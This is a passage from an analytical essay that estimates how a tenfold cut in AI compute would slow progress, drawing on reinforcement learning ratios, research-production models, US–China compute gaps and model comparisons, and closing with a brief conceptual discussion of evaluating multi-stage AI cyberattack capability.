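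By Ord's ratios, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives the same gain as a third of an order of magnitude more pretraining compute. This estimate of the slowdown assumes that pretraining compute grows 5x a year, algorithms improve 3x a year, and reinforcement learning compute grew 100x a year during the boost. The last assumption fits Ord's view that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold from o1 to o3 and tenfold again for GPT-5. The table gives all gains in orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

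| Period | Gain per year from reinforcement learning | Total gain per year | Loss from a tenfold cut | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boost | 0 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| During the boost | 0.67 | 1.84 | 1.04 | 7 months |
| After the boost | 0.23 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 11 months |

During the boost, a developer facing a compute cut could have kept all of its reinforcement learning, because that needed so few chips. The seven-month estimate is slightly low, however, because the developer would also have had less room to keep increasing reinforcement learning while it still took little compute. After the boost, the cut reduces both kinds of training, and the developer takes longer to catch up. If reinforcement learning is worth twice as much as Ord estimates, the delay after the boost is 12 months instead of 11, so the conversion does not depend much on his disputed ratio.

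On these assumptions, progress slows by about a quarter when the boost ends. It doesn't fall back to its pace before the boost, because reinforcement learning compute still grows with total compute. A 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons would lengthen to about 4.7 months.

There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. If reinforcement learning compute began at 1 percent of pretraining compute when o1 came out in late 2024, it would have caught up after about 18 months, in mid-2026. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found the 3.6-month doubling time in November. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is even harder to reconcile with a slowdown, because its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, covers the months when developers were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would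 stop progress from accelerating further.

AI's help with research, which METR credits with most of the recent acceleration, may have replaced the boost. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, and that a shortage of compute could still slow research later. Companies publish too little about how they divide their compute for outsiders to separate these causes. The one-time-boost argument is probably right that increases in reinforcement learning that need little extra compute must end, but its forecast that AI progress would slow by late 2026 has failed so far.

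The boost probably also varied across tasks, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America makes this point about choosing a research direction. A return to slower progress would matter less for tasks that got little boost.

### Can longer runs make up for a cut?

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

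1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a compute cut halves the success rate to 5 percent, 20 attempts give nearly the same chance. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and they don't help on tasks where the weaker model never succeeds.

Cheng and colleagues found that on most of their mathematics tests, reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it within 1,024 attempts. On those tests, many attempts by the original model could therefore replace the extra training. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, reinforcement learning raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

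Longer reasoning has limits too. Ord notes that on some benchmarks, scores level off below 80 percent however long the model runs. A model also has to learn to reason at length, which takes compute during reinforcement learning. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, 64 of the 80 chips only generated answers for the model to learn from.

Even where longer runs work, a cut to all compute leaves fewer chips for them. Suppose a developer, ignoring research experiments, spends 20 units of compute on pretraining, 20 on reinforcement learning and 60 on running models for users, and each share is cut tenfold. By Ord's ratios, the next model would need about 32 times as much reasoning to make up for the lost pretraining and three times as much to make up for the lost reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much in total. The model would also be about a third as large, so each token would take about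 a third as much compute, and each task would take about 32 times as much compute as before. With a tenth of the chips for running models, the developer could complete only one task for every 316 it completed before.

The developer could also divide the ten units differently.

| Choice after the cut | Units for training | Units for running | Delay to new models | Tasks completed at the usual length | Tasks completed if longer runs restore the lost ability |
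|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old shares | 4 | 6 | 11 months | 32% | 0.3% |
| Favor training | 8 | 2 | 8 months | 7% | 0.3% |
| Favor users | 1 | 9 | 18 months | 95% | 0.06% |

Favoring training saves three months, but the developer can then serve only 7 percent of its old workload. It can serve almost the whole workload if it favors users instead, but with a much weaker model. However it divides the chips, the developer can complete at most about 0.4 percent of its old workload at the old level of ability.

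The percentages depend on Ord's uncertain ratios, and better methods would improve them. For example, during reinforcement learning, Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning, and the model learned to solve some problems with far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, though part of that drop comes from better chips, which developers might not be able to buy during a cut.

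The developer still has the model it trained before the cut. It could stop training and use all ten units to run that model, completing 17 percent of its old workload with no loss of ability. If the developer ran the old model 100 times longer on each task, the model might match the one the developer would otherwise have trained about 11 months later, but it would complete only 0.17 percent as many tasks as before the cut. That would be useless for a service with millions of users, but it could be enough for a company or government that cared about a few hard problems.

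## How much slower does progress run while compute stays cut?

Developers use chips to test research ideas as well as to train and run models, so a lasting compute cut also slows the improvement of algorithms. According to a 2026 model, a developer held at a tenth of its compute would progress about six times more slowly than one whose compute had merely stopped growing. At that rate, a one-year cut would lose about 10 months of progress and a two-year cut about 20. Developers probably wouldn't recover most of that time after the chips come back.

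### Why better algorithms need experiments

Researchers find better algorithms largely by training models in different ways and comparing the results. To describe how compute affects this work, Whitfill and colleagues borrowed an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−p) · X^λ.

- A is the efficiency of the algorithms.
- X is the compute used for experiments.
- λ sets how much extra experiments help.
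- p sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- c is a constant.

Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a yearly rate of c·X^λ/A^p. If p is 1, developers who have doubled the efficiency of their algorithms need twice the research effort for the next 1 percent gain. Experiments therefore have to keep growing for algorithms to improve at a steady rate. If X grows at a constant rate x, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/p)·x. When A grows faster than that, new ideas get harder to find faster than the growth in experiments can make up for, so progress slows. When A grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

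The time horizon grows at 0.454 times the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithms. In the long run, both of these grow in proportion to the growth rate of total research compute, so halving compute growth halves the horizon's growth. Adding human researchers to the equation hardly changes this, since horizon growth then slows by about 45 percent instead of 50.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50 percent success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggested. At 80 percent success, the delay would be seven years. Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. If compute has diminishing returns, the delays also lengthen, and one-week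 tasks at 50 percent success are delayed by seven years instead of two.

The dates already look too late. With a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) are 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach them around September 2027. Horizons now grow about twice as fast as they did when Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model. This fits the model only if research compute has also started growing about twice as fast. Otherwise, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as research by AI.

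### If compute stops growing

Under the equation behind the proportional rule, progress slows towards zero when compute stops growing, but never reaches it. The rule itself implies that horizons stop growing as soon as compute does, because it describes only the rate at which progress settles after a change. Whitfill and colleagues justify using the rule because, while compute grows quickly, progress gets halfway to its new rate within months.

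If p is 1 and algorithms were improving 3x a year when compute stopped growing, their efficiency then rises linearly instead of exponentially.

| Years after compute stops growing | Algorithmic gain at the old pace | Algorithmic gain with compute frozen | Growth of the horizon at the old pace | Growth of the horizon with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.1x | 3.3x | 1.4x |
| 2 | 9x | 3.2x | 11x | 1.7x |
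| 3 | 27x | 4.3x | 35x | 1.9x |

A freeze would therefore be a strong measure by itself, provided that research really does depend on experiments this much.

The equation also changes the estimate for a one-time tenfold cut after which compute resumes its old growth. The standard formula gives a delay of ten months. In this model, the delay starts at ten months because the developer keeps the algorithms it already has, but it then grows because fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress for a while. All progress in the model ultimately comes from compute, so over the following years the developer approaches the position the field would have had if compute had always been ten times lower. If compute grows 5x a year, that is a delay of 17 months.

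### Why a lasting cut needs a different model

In some better-known models of AI progress, a compute cut has a much smaller effect. These include Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model, a simulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They calculate effective compute by multiplying two stocks: all the training compute a developer has used so far and the current efficiency of its algorithms.

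After a compute cut, a developer adds to the first stock more slowly. In these models, a developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips keeps its stock of past training, and its algorithms go on improving. If algorithms contribute 1 order of magnitude a year and compute contributes 0.7, losing nearly all of compute's contribution slows progress by about 40 percent. The slowdown is about half or less whenever algorithms contribute most of the progress.

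That is too small, because a developer benefits from a new algorithm only after training a model with it, and that training takes ten times as long with a tenth of the chips. Multiplying the stocks leaves out this training time. If a developer has used 10²⁶ FLOP and then discovers an algorithm that is twice as efficient, the calculation doubles its effective compute on the day of the discovery, as if the new algorithm had improved training runs that finished years ago.

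Dividing the stock of past training by ten would be the opposite mistake. It implies that capability falls tenfold on the first day, even though the developer still has its best model and can keep training it.

A 2026 LessWrong model, adapted from the AI Futures Model, avoids both problems by treating training as a flow:

dE/dt = T · A,

where E is effective compute, T is the number of FLOP per year used for training and A is again the efficiency of the algorithms. A better algorithm makes each future operation more valuable and leaves past ones unchanged. It is as if the developer were always continuing one long training run.

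### Deriving the slowdown

The rate of progress is the growth rate of E, and this rate equals T·A/E. A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces the rate tenfold. Algorithms then keep improving while E hardly rises, so the rate partly recovers and eventually settles.

To find where the slowdown settles, we can compare a developer whose compute is frozen at the old level with one frozen at a tenth of that level. N is how many times slower the second developer progresses when both have the same capability, and r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort.

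1. The second developer has a tenth of the training compute but is only N times slower. Since the rate is T·A/E and both have the same E, its algorithms must be 10/N times better.
2. Better algorithms are harder to improve, by a factor of (10/N)^p. Research effort is also r times lower, so its algorithms improve r·(10/N)^p times more slowly.
3. Once the rate has settled, capability slows by the same factor as algorithms do. N therefore equals r·(10/N)^p, which gives

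N^(1+p) = r · 10^p.

The extreme cases make sense. If ideas never get harder to find, p is zero and N equals r, so progress slows only as much as research effort does. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, N approaches 10. The developer then can't make up for lost training with better algorithms, and progress slows by as much as compute was cut.

A plausible value of r comes from a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa (2026) used in a note for METR. In the formula, research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor stays the same, a tenfold compute cut slows research by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. The table gives N for this and other values of r.

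| Fall in research effort (r) | N if p = 0.5 | N if p = 1.5 | N if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2.8x | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 5x | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 10x | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Simulations with the adapted model gave a median slowdown of 6x, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5x to 8x. The simulations cut compute by the same proportion for experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. The slowdown depended little on the capability level at the time of the cut, though the median fell to about 5x for a cut two years before AI can fully automate coding.

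Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms are improving now. It also matters how much that pace depends on experiments, and the estimate for this came from a poll of AI researchers. The model also assumes that a given percentage cut in experiments has the same effect at every level down to a tenth of the original amount, a range in which nobody has much experience.

A real cut might slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts, because developers in the model can continue one training run forever. In practice, some improvements require training a new design from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips.

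### One-year and two-year cuts

At a sixth of the normal speed, a one-year cut allows two months of progress and loses ten, while a two-year cut allows four months and loses 20. The 80 percent interval for the loss is about 8.6 to 10.5 months for a one-year cut and 17 to 21 months for a two-year cut. The true loss should be slightly above 10 and 20 months, since progress starts out ten times slower and gradually recovers to six times slower. If it stayed ten times slower all year, a one-year cut would lose 10.8 months.

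These losses are relative to a baseline in which compute had stopped growing, but developers expect it to keep growing. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year.

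Changing the comparison makes little difference to the total, because so little progress happens during the cut. Suppose that without the cut, compute would have grown 5x a year and algorithms would have improved 3x a year. The one-year cut then loses about ten months in the flow model, and the two-year cut loses about 21. Freezing compute instead would lose about four months in one year and 11 in two, even if algorithms kept improving at 3x a year. So a large part of the loss comes from stopping compute growth and would occur without switching off any chips.

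While the chips are off, the flow model gives nearly the same result as Buterin's estimate, which counts the whole length of a cut as time gained. The standard formula gives a much lower figure for the two-year cut because it assumes that compute starts growing again from its reduced level and that research continues as before.

A deeper cut adds little lost time. With r calculated from Greenblatt's formula and p at 1.5, a 99 percent cut makes progress about 36 times slower, so a one-year cut loses 11.7 months of progress instead of ten.

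### What developers regain when the chips return

Suppose compute returns to its old level after a year, and research effort would otherwise have stayed constant. The developer is then about ten months behind, because it has done less training and discovered fewer algorithms.

Once the chips are back, the developer can make up for the missing training. It adds to E at ten times the reduced rate, so the amount it missed shrinks as a share of the total. Catching up this way takes a year or more in the flow model. A developer that was already going to train its next model from scratch could catch up in one full-sized run.

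The missing research is harder to replace. A year at 1/r of the usual effort produces 12/r months of research at the usual pace, so the developer is permanently 12 − 12/r months behind. If r is 2.8, the developer does 4.3 months of research in the year and remains 7.7 months behind.

The next table keeps the slowdown at 6x and varies r, with p adjusted to fit.

| Fall in research effort (r) | Value of p that gives a 6x slowdown | Behind when the chips return | Behind in the long run | Regained |
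|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 10 months | 0 months | 10 months |
| 2x | 2.2 | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2.8x | 1.5 | 10 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 4x | 0.8 | 10 months | 9 months | 1 month |
| 6x | 0 | 10 months | 10 months | 0 months |

Two developers could therefore lose the same ten months during a cut and recover very differently afterwards, which matters a great deal to someone who wants a temporary pause. If research hardly depends on experiments, capabilities catch up with their old path after the cut in a burst of unusually fast progress, but they catch up little if research depends heavily on experiments.

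The permanent loss could be smaller than the table suggests. Researchers with few chips would still have time to think, and might collect promising ideas to test when the chips came back. Some of the research would then need only experiments, and developers could temporarily give experiments a larger share of their compute.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

AI does a growing share of research work. If it can replace experiments, r is small and developers recover well from a cut. The best evidence on this is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although Anthropic was gaining compute at the time.

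METR's staff examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, one year brings roughly two years of progress at the old pace. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

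Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change in pace, and that the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4x, which includes other companies' models. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

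Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 if its help accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guessed. Lorica says other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That part would bear most directly on a compute cut. METR quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

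#### How much faster must researchers be?

If AI is the cause, it must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Capability also depends on training compute, whose growth has not doubled. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Algorithms come from labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments don't speed up, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
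3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace might now take a speed-up of about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x from internal models, which fits surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

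Kwa reached a lower number in July, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they now get about √8, or 2.8 times, as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then be 1.8 times as fast. With compute growing 5x a year and algorithms previously improving 3x a year, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. AI may well have improved since July and probably helps with more than code, which would raise these figures. But AI also tends to write longer code than people for the same job, which would make even 2.8 too high.

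Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to growth in research compute as another way to close the gap. A company whose researchers work faster can use more experiments, so it has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. Under Greenblatt's formula, making research three times as fast would take a 7.4-fold speedup in labor alone, or a threefold increase in both labor and research compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration and that this result favors rules restricting research compute.

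METR's claim that compute growth does not explain the acceleration is about training compute, so it doesn't directly contradict Tadepalli. Davidson contradicts Tadepalli by assuming that labor growth has sped up but compute growth has not. The public spending figures don't show who is right because they combine research with serving customers. If Tadepalli is right, the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues has also been more accurate than the dates they projected.

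#### From adding labor to removing compute

Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strongest view of compute bottlenecks, that faster labor achieves almost nothing unless experiments speed up too. But he still considers later bottlenecks and scale-dependent algorithms possible, so he only slightly changed his view of how far labor can replace compute.

Adding labor and removing compute are different tests of how research speed depends on its inputs. Suppose labor L and experiment compute X both start at 1. If research speed is √(L·X), the two are fairly good substitutes. If it is 2/(1/L + 1/X), the scarcer input matters more.

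| Change | Speed under √(L·X) | Speed under 2/(1/L + 1/X) |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the labor | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Ten times the labor | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| A tenth of the experiments | 0.32 | 0.18 |

With four times the labor, the formulas differ by less than METR's margin of error. With a tenth of the experiments, one implies that research slows about threefold and the other that it slows more than fivefold. (The second formula can never give a speed above 2, which is the bottom of Cotra's range for algorithms, so the evidence does count somewhat against it.)

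Greenblatt's formula is closer to the first. Even so, researchers would have to work 6.6 times faster than they do now to offset a tenfold cut in experiments, and the same cut would take away most of the chips that run their AI assistants.

AI assistance could therefore make research more vulnerable to a compute cut. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times faster, as Cotra suggests, and a cut halves that advantage. Research effort then falls by a factor of 4.1 instead of 2.8, and with p at 1.5 overall progress is seven times slower instead of six. If the advantage disappeared, both research and overall progress would be ten times slower. Nearly all research labor would run on chips by the time a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team working without AI, which Lifland and colleagues now expect at some point in 2027.

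The LessWrong model gives less weight to lost AI labor because it assumes AI labor will be so plentiful that experiments will limit research anyway. A developer could also soften the loss a little by choosing which of its remaining chips to use for AI researchers and which for experiments.

At the other extreme, AI researchers might learn to make progress with almost no experiments, so a compute cut would leave research effort unchanged. With p at 1.5, overall progress would still be four times slower, because training the improved models would take chips.

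## What do real compute gaps between developers show?

Chinese developers have roughly a seventh of the computing power of American ones, and their best models have trailed by about seven months. That works out to a lag of about eight months for each tenfold difference in compute, close to the figures from the standard formula and from benchmark scores. A worldwide cut would probably delay progress by more than this, because developers with few chips can now learn from developers with many, and if everyone lost chips at once, nobody would be ahead to learn from.

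### How far behind are the followers?

American developers have built every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A more recent measurement covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released by then and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

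Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level with an older one if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time, which is generous to the open-weight models. Requiring a higher score outright gives a lag of six months instead of four. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and the best models take about seven months to gain 8 points at their recent pace. Because the estimate depends this much on the method, much of the difference between the Chinese and open-weight figures may come from the method too. The leading open-weight models of early 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, were Chinese anyway.

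Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

Moonshot has since released a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 ranked third on an outside index, behind those two models. These results could mean that the lag has shrunk since May, but estimates from November are no shorter. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag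 of up to nine months.

*US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index instead found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart. This gap is consistent with a lag of several months, since gaining a few points near the top of a benchmark can take that long.

### How large is the compute gap?

The most detailed recent comparison covers single data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They worked out the buildings' power capacity by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000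 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much.

By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI data center had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, a level Horinger reached in August 2026. The largest sites are therefore about two years apart, while the models are closer to seven months apart.

One site is a poor measure of what Chinese developers can use, though. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Many Chinese developers also train on American chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 25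 times less compute than Nvidia, but we can't use that figure either, because it leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers use.

National totals are better for this purpose. Wang puts US compute at about seven times China's. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used a factor of five in 2025, when it expected China to be three to six months behind. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and tentatively estimated that export controls made their compute 60 percent more expensive. These last two figures imply a 6.4-fold gap in newly bought compute.

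But a national total includes chips used to serve customers and chips owned by companies that train no frontier models. AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many users. The compute used for individual training runs would be the best measure if developers published it. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, and labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative.

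### Months per factor of ten

The standard formula can be turned around to give

months per factor of ten = lag / log₁₀(compute gap).

| Lag | Compute gap | Months per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023) | 7x (Freedom Frequency, national totals) | 8 |
| 6 to 9 months (Freedom Frequency) | 7x (same article) | 7 to 11 |
| 3 to 6 months (AI Futures Project, expected in 2025) | 5x (same article) | 4 to 9 |
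| 7 months (Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023) | 14x (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 6 |
| 4 to 6 months (Epoch AI, open-weight models) | 11x (training of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5) | 4 to 6 |
| 4 to 6 months (Epoch AI, open-weight models) | 86x (training of Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) | 2 to 3 |

The choice of compute gap affects the result more than the choice of lag. If we knew only that the gap was between 3x and 30x, a seven-month lag would imply anywhere from 15 months per factor of ten in compute (at 3x) to five months (at 30x).

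The last row also shows how comparing two companies can mislead. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, so Grok 4's extra compute is better evidence of xAI's efficiency than of the value of chips. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3 a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 3 scored three points lower, although Epoch AI estimates that it used about ten times as much training compute.

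### What is it worth to have a leader?

The standard formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old pace. This is roughly true for Chinese developers, because they can read published research and adopt methods that others found with more chips. At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the formula predicts a lag of 8.6 months for a sevenfold compute deficit. That is within Wang's range of six to nine months, so the formula describes followers fairly well.

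A worldwide cut would be different, because the field would have to find new methods with the chips it had left. In Whitfill and colleagues' research model, a field that had always had a seventh of the compute would be 14 or 15 months behind if compute grows fivefold a year. Chinese developers are about half that far behind. The difference of about seven months might come from having a leader to learn from, but it also includes any error in the estimated compute gap or in the model.

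Besides copying ideas, followers can distill a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, which passes on some of the ability that the stronger model gained from its compute. Anthropic wants policymakers to tighten chip controls and to disrupt Chinese efforts to distill American models. The request about distillation suggests that Anthropic thinks it narrows the gap, though Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells models that others might distill.

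Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. If better algorithms alone explained this, the compute needed to match GPT-5 would be falling by roughly 100x a year, but Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10x a year. Distillation, tuning for benchmarks, or an overestimate of GPT-5's compute could each explain part of the difference.

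Some biases run the other way. American companies have more revenue and attract many of the best engineers, including Chinese ones, as Wang notes. These advantages lengthen the lag, and the calculation wrongly attributes all of it to chips. (Not entirely wrongly, since Wang thinks access to compute is one reason the engineers move.)

It would be more informative to see whether the lag changes when the compute gap does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the compute of the world's largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, as it has since August 2024, it will be about 36 times Horinger's by then, up from 14. If the gap between the countries widened in the same proportion, the lag should grow by about four months under the formula. If the lag stayed the same, that would suggest that copying can make up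 for a growing shortage of chips. A crackdown on distillation, which Ahmed lists among the pressures on Chinese developers, would make such a result harder to interpret, but it could also show how much distillation had been helping.

### When one developer changes scale

Comparing models from a single company removes most of the difference in skill between developers. Unfortunately, the best-known cases lack reliable compute figures.

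OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It scored 0.49 units above GPT-4 on the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, or about 12 ECI points. OpenAI did not disclose the model's training compute. If it used ten times as much as GPT-4, the nine points that a tenfold increase usually adds would account for most of the gain.

Even so, many users were disappointed, and the comparison with other models released around then helps explain why. GPT-4.5's score converts to an ECI of about 137. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released the same month, scored 142 with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper to run, scored 138 less than two months later. The comparison implies that a factor of ten in training compute was worth less than two months if GPT-4.1 took a tenth as much as GPT-4.5, or a little over five months if it took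 half. Either way, GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that compute had stopped helping, and better evidence that OpenAI could by then have used it for something more useful than a larger pretraining run.

Claude Mythos Preview looked like the opposite case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, growth after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, which would make those two months worth more than eight months of earlier progress. But the ratio falls to 1.86 if the fast period starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, so the estimate depends too much on one new model to establish a trend yet.

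Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts the jump as six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates placed Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but one reader pointed out that these were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they are not independent measurements. Todd considers four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and faster research thanks to AI. He finds the first two most plausible. The evidence for the compute explanation is that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

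Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which makes a useful comparison. Mythos was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. Allowing for the nine days, the two models are about 4.5 points apart, or four months at the trend's pace of 13.6 points a year. What this implies for compute depends on two guesses:

- If Mythos is five times as large and Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, it took five times the compute, and a factor of ten is worth about six months.
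- If Anthropic also used five times as much text, it took 25 times the compute, and a factor of ten is worth about three months.

Both figures would be too low if Opus 4.7 had learned from Mythos's outputs, and the price might reflect demand as much as size.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company was saying directly that compute helped, but without the amount of compute or its share of the credit, we can't use the report to convert a compute cut into lost time. The company's explanation has also shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major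 factor in recent gains, as The News International reported.

Compute estimates also exist for both models in a less famous pair, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days apart in August 2025. Epoch AI is confident that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its speculative figure for GPT-5 is about 13 times that. The models scored 141 and 150, a gap of about eight points per factor of ten in compute, which is close to the nine that Ho, Denain and colleagues found in Meta's models. The first model to pass gpt-oss-120b's score was o1, seven and a half months earlier, so a factor of ten in compute corresponds to a little under seven months.

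If GPT-5 took twice the estimated compute, the answer would be five months, and if it took half, nine months. The smaller model's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 135 to 148. OpenAI already had larger models and the methods developed for them when it made gpt-oss-120b, so even this comparison leaves out how a worldwide compute cut would affect research.

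## What does a tenfold cut mean for dangerous capabilities?

A tenfold compute cut delays dangerous capabilities by about as long as other capabilities, but how much harm it prevents depends on timing. If the cut comes shortly before models become dangerous, it can delay the harm by most of a year. If it comes shortly afterwards, the dangerous models already exist, and the cut mainly limits how many copies can run. The cut is hard to time because nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

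### How harm can jump while ability rises steadily

An attack fails if any of its stages fails. A hacker who wants a company's data has to get into the network, take control of a computer, reach the machine that holds the data and copy the data out. Suppose a model manages three of these stages 90 percent of the time and the fourth only 5 percent of the time. The whole attack succeeds 3.6 percent of the time. If the next model manages the difficult stage half the time and is no better at the others, its average success per stage rises from 69 to 80 percent, but the whole attack succeeds ten times as often.

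An average score can therefore hide the skill that matters most. This is one reason to test models on the whole chain of an attack, as *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes. According to *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Irregular, models commonly do well at single tasks, such as analyzing a network, but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

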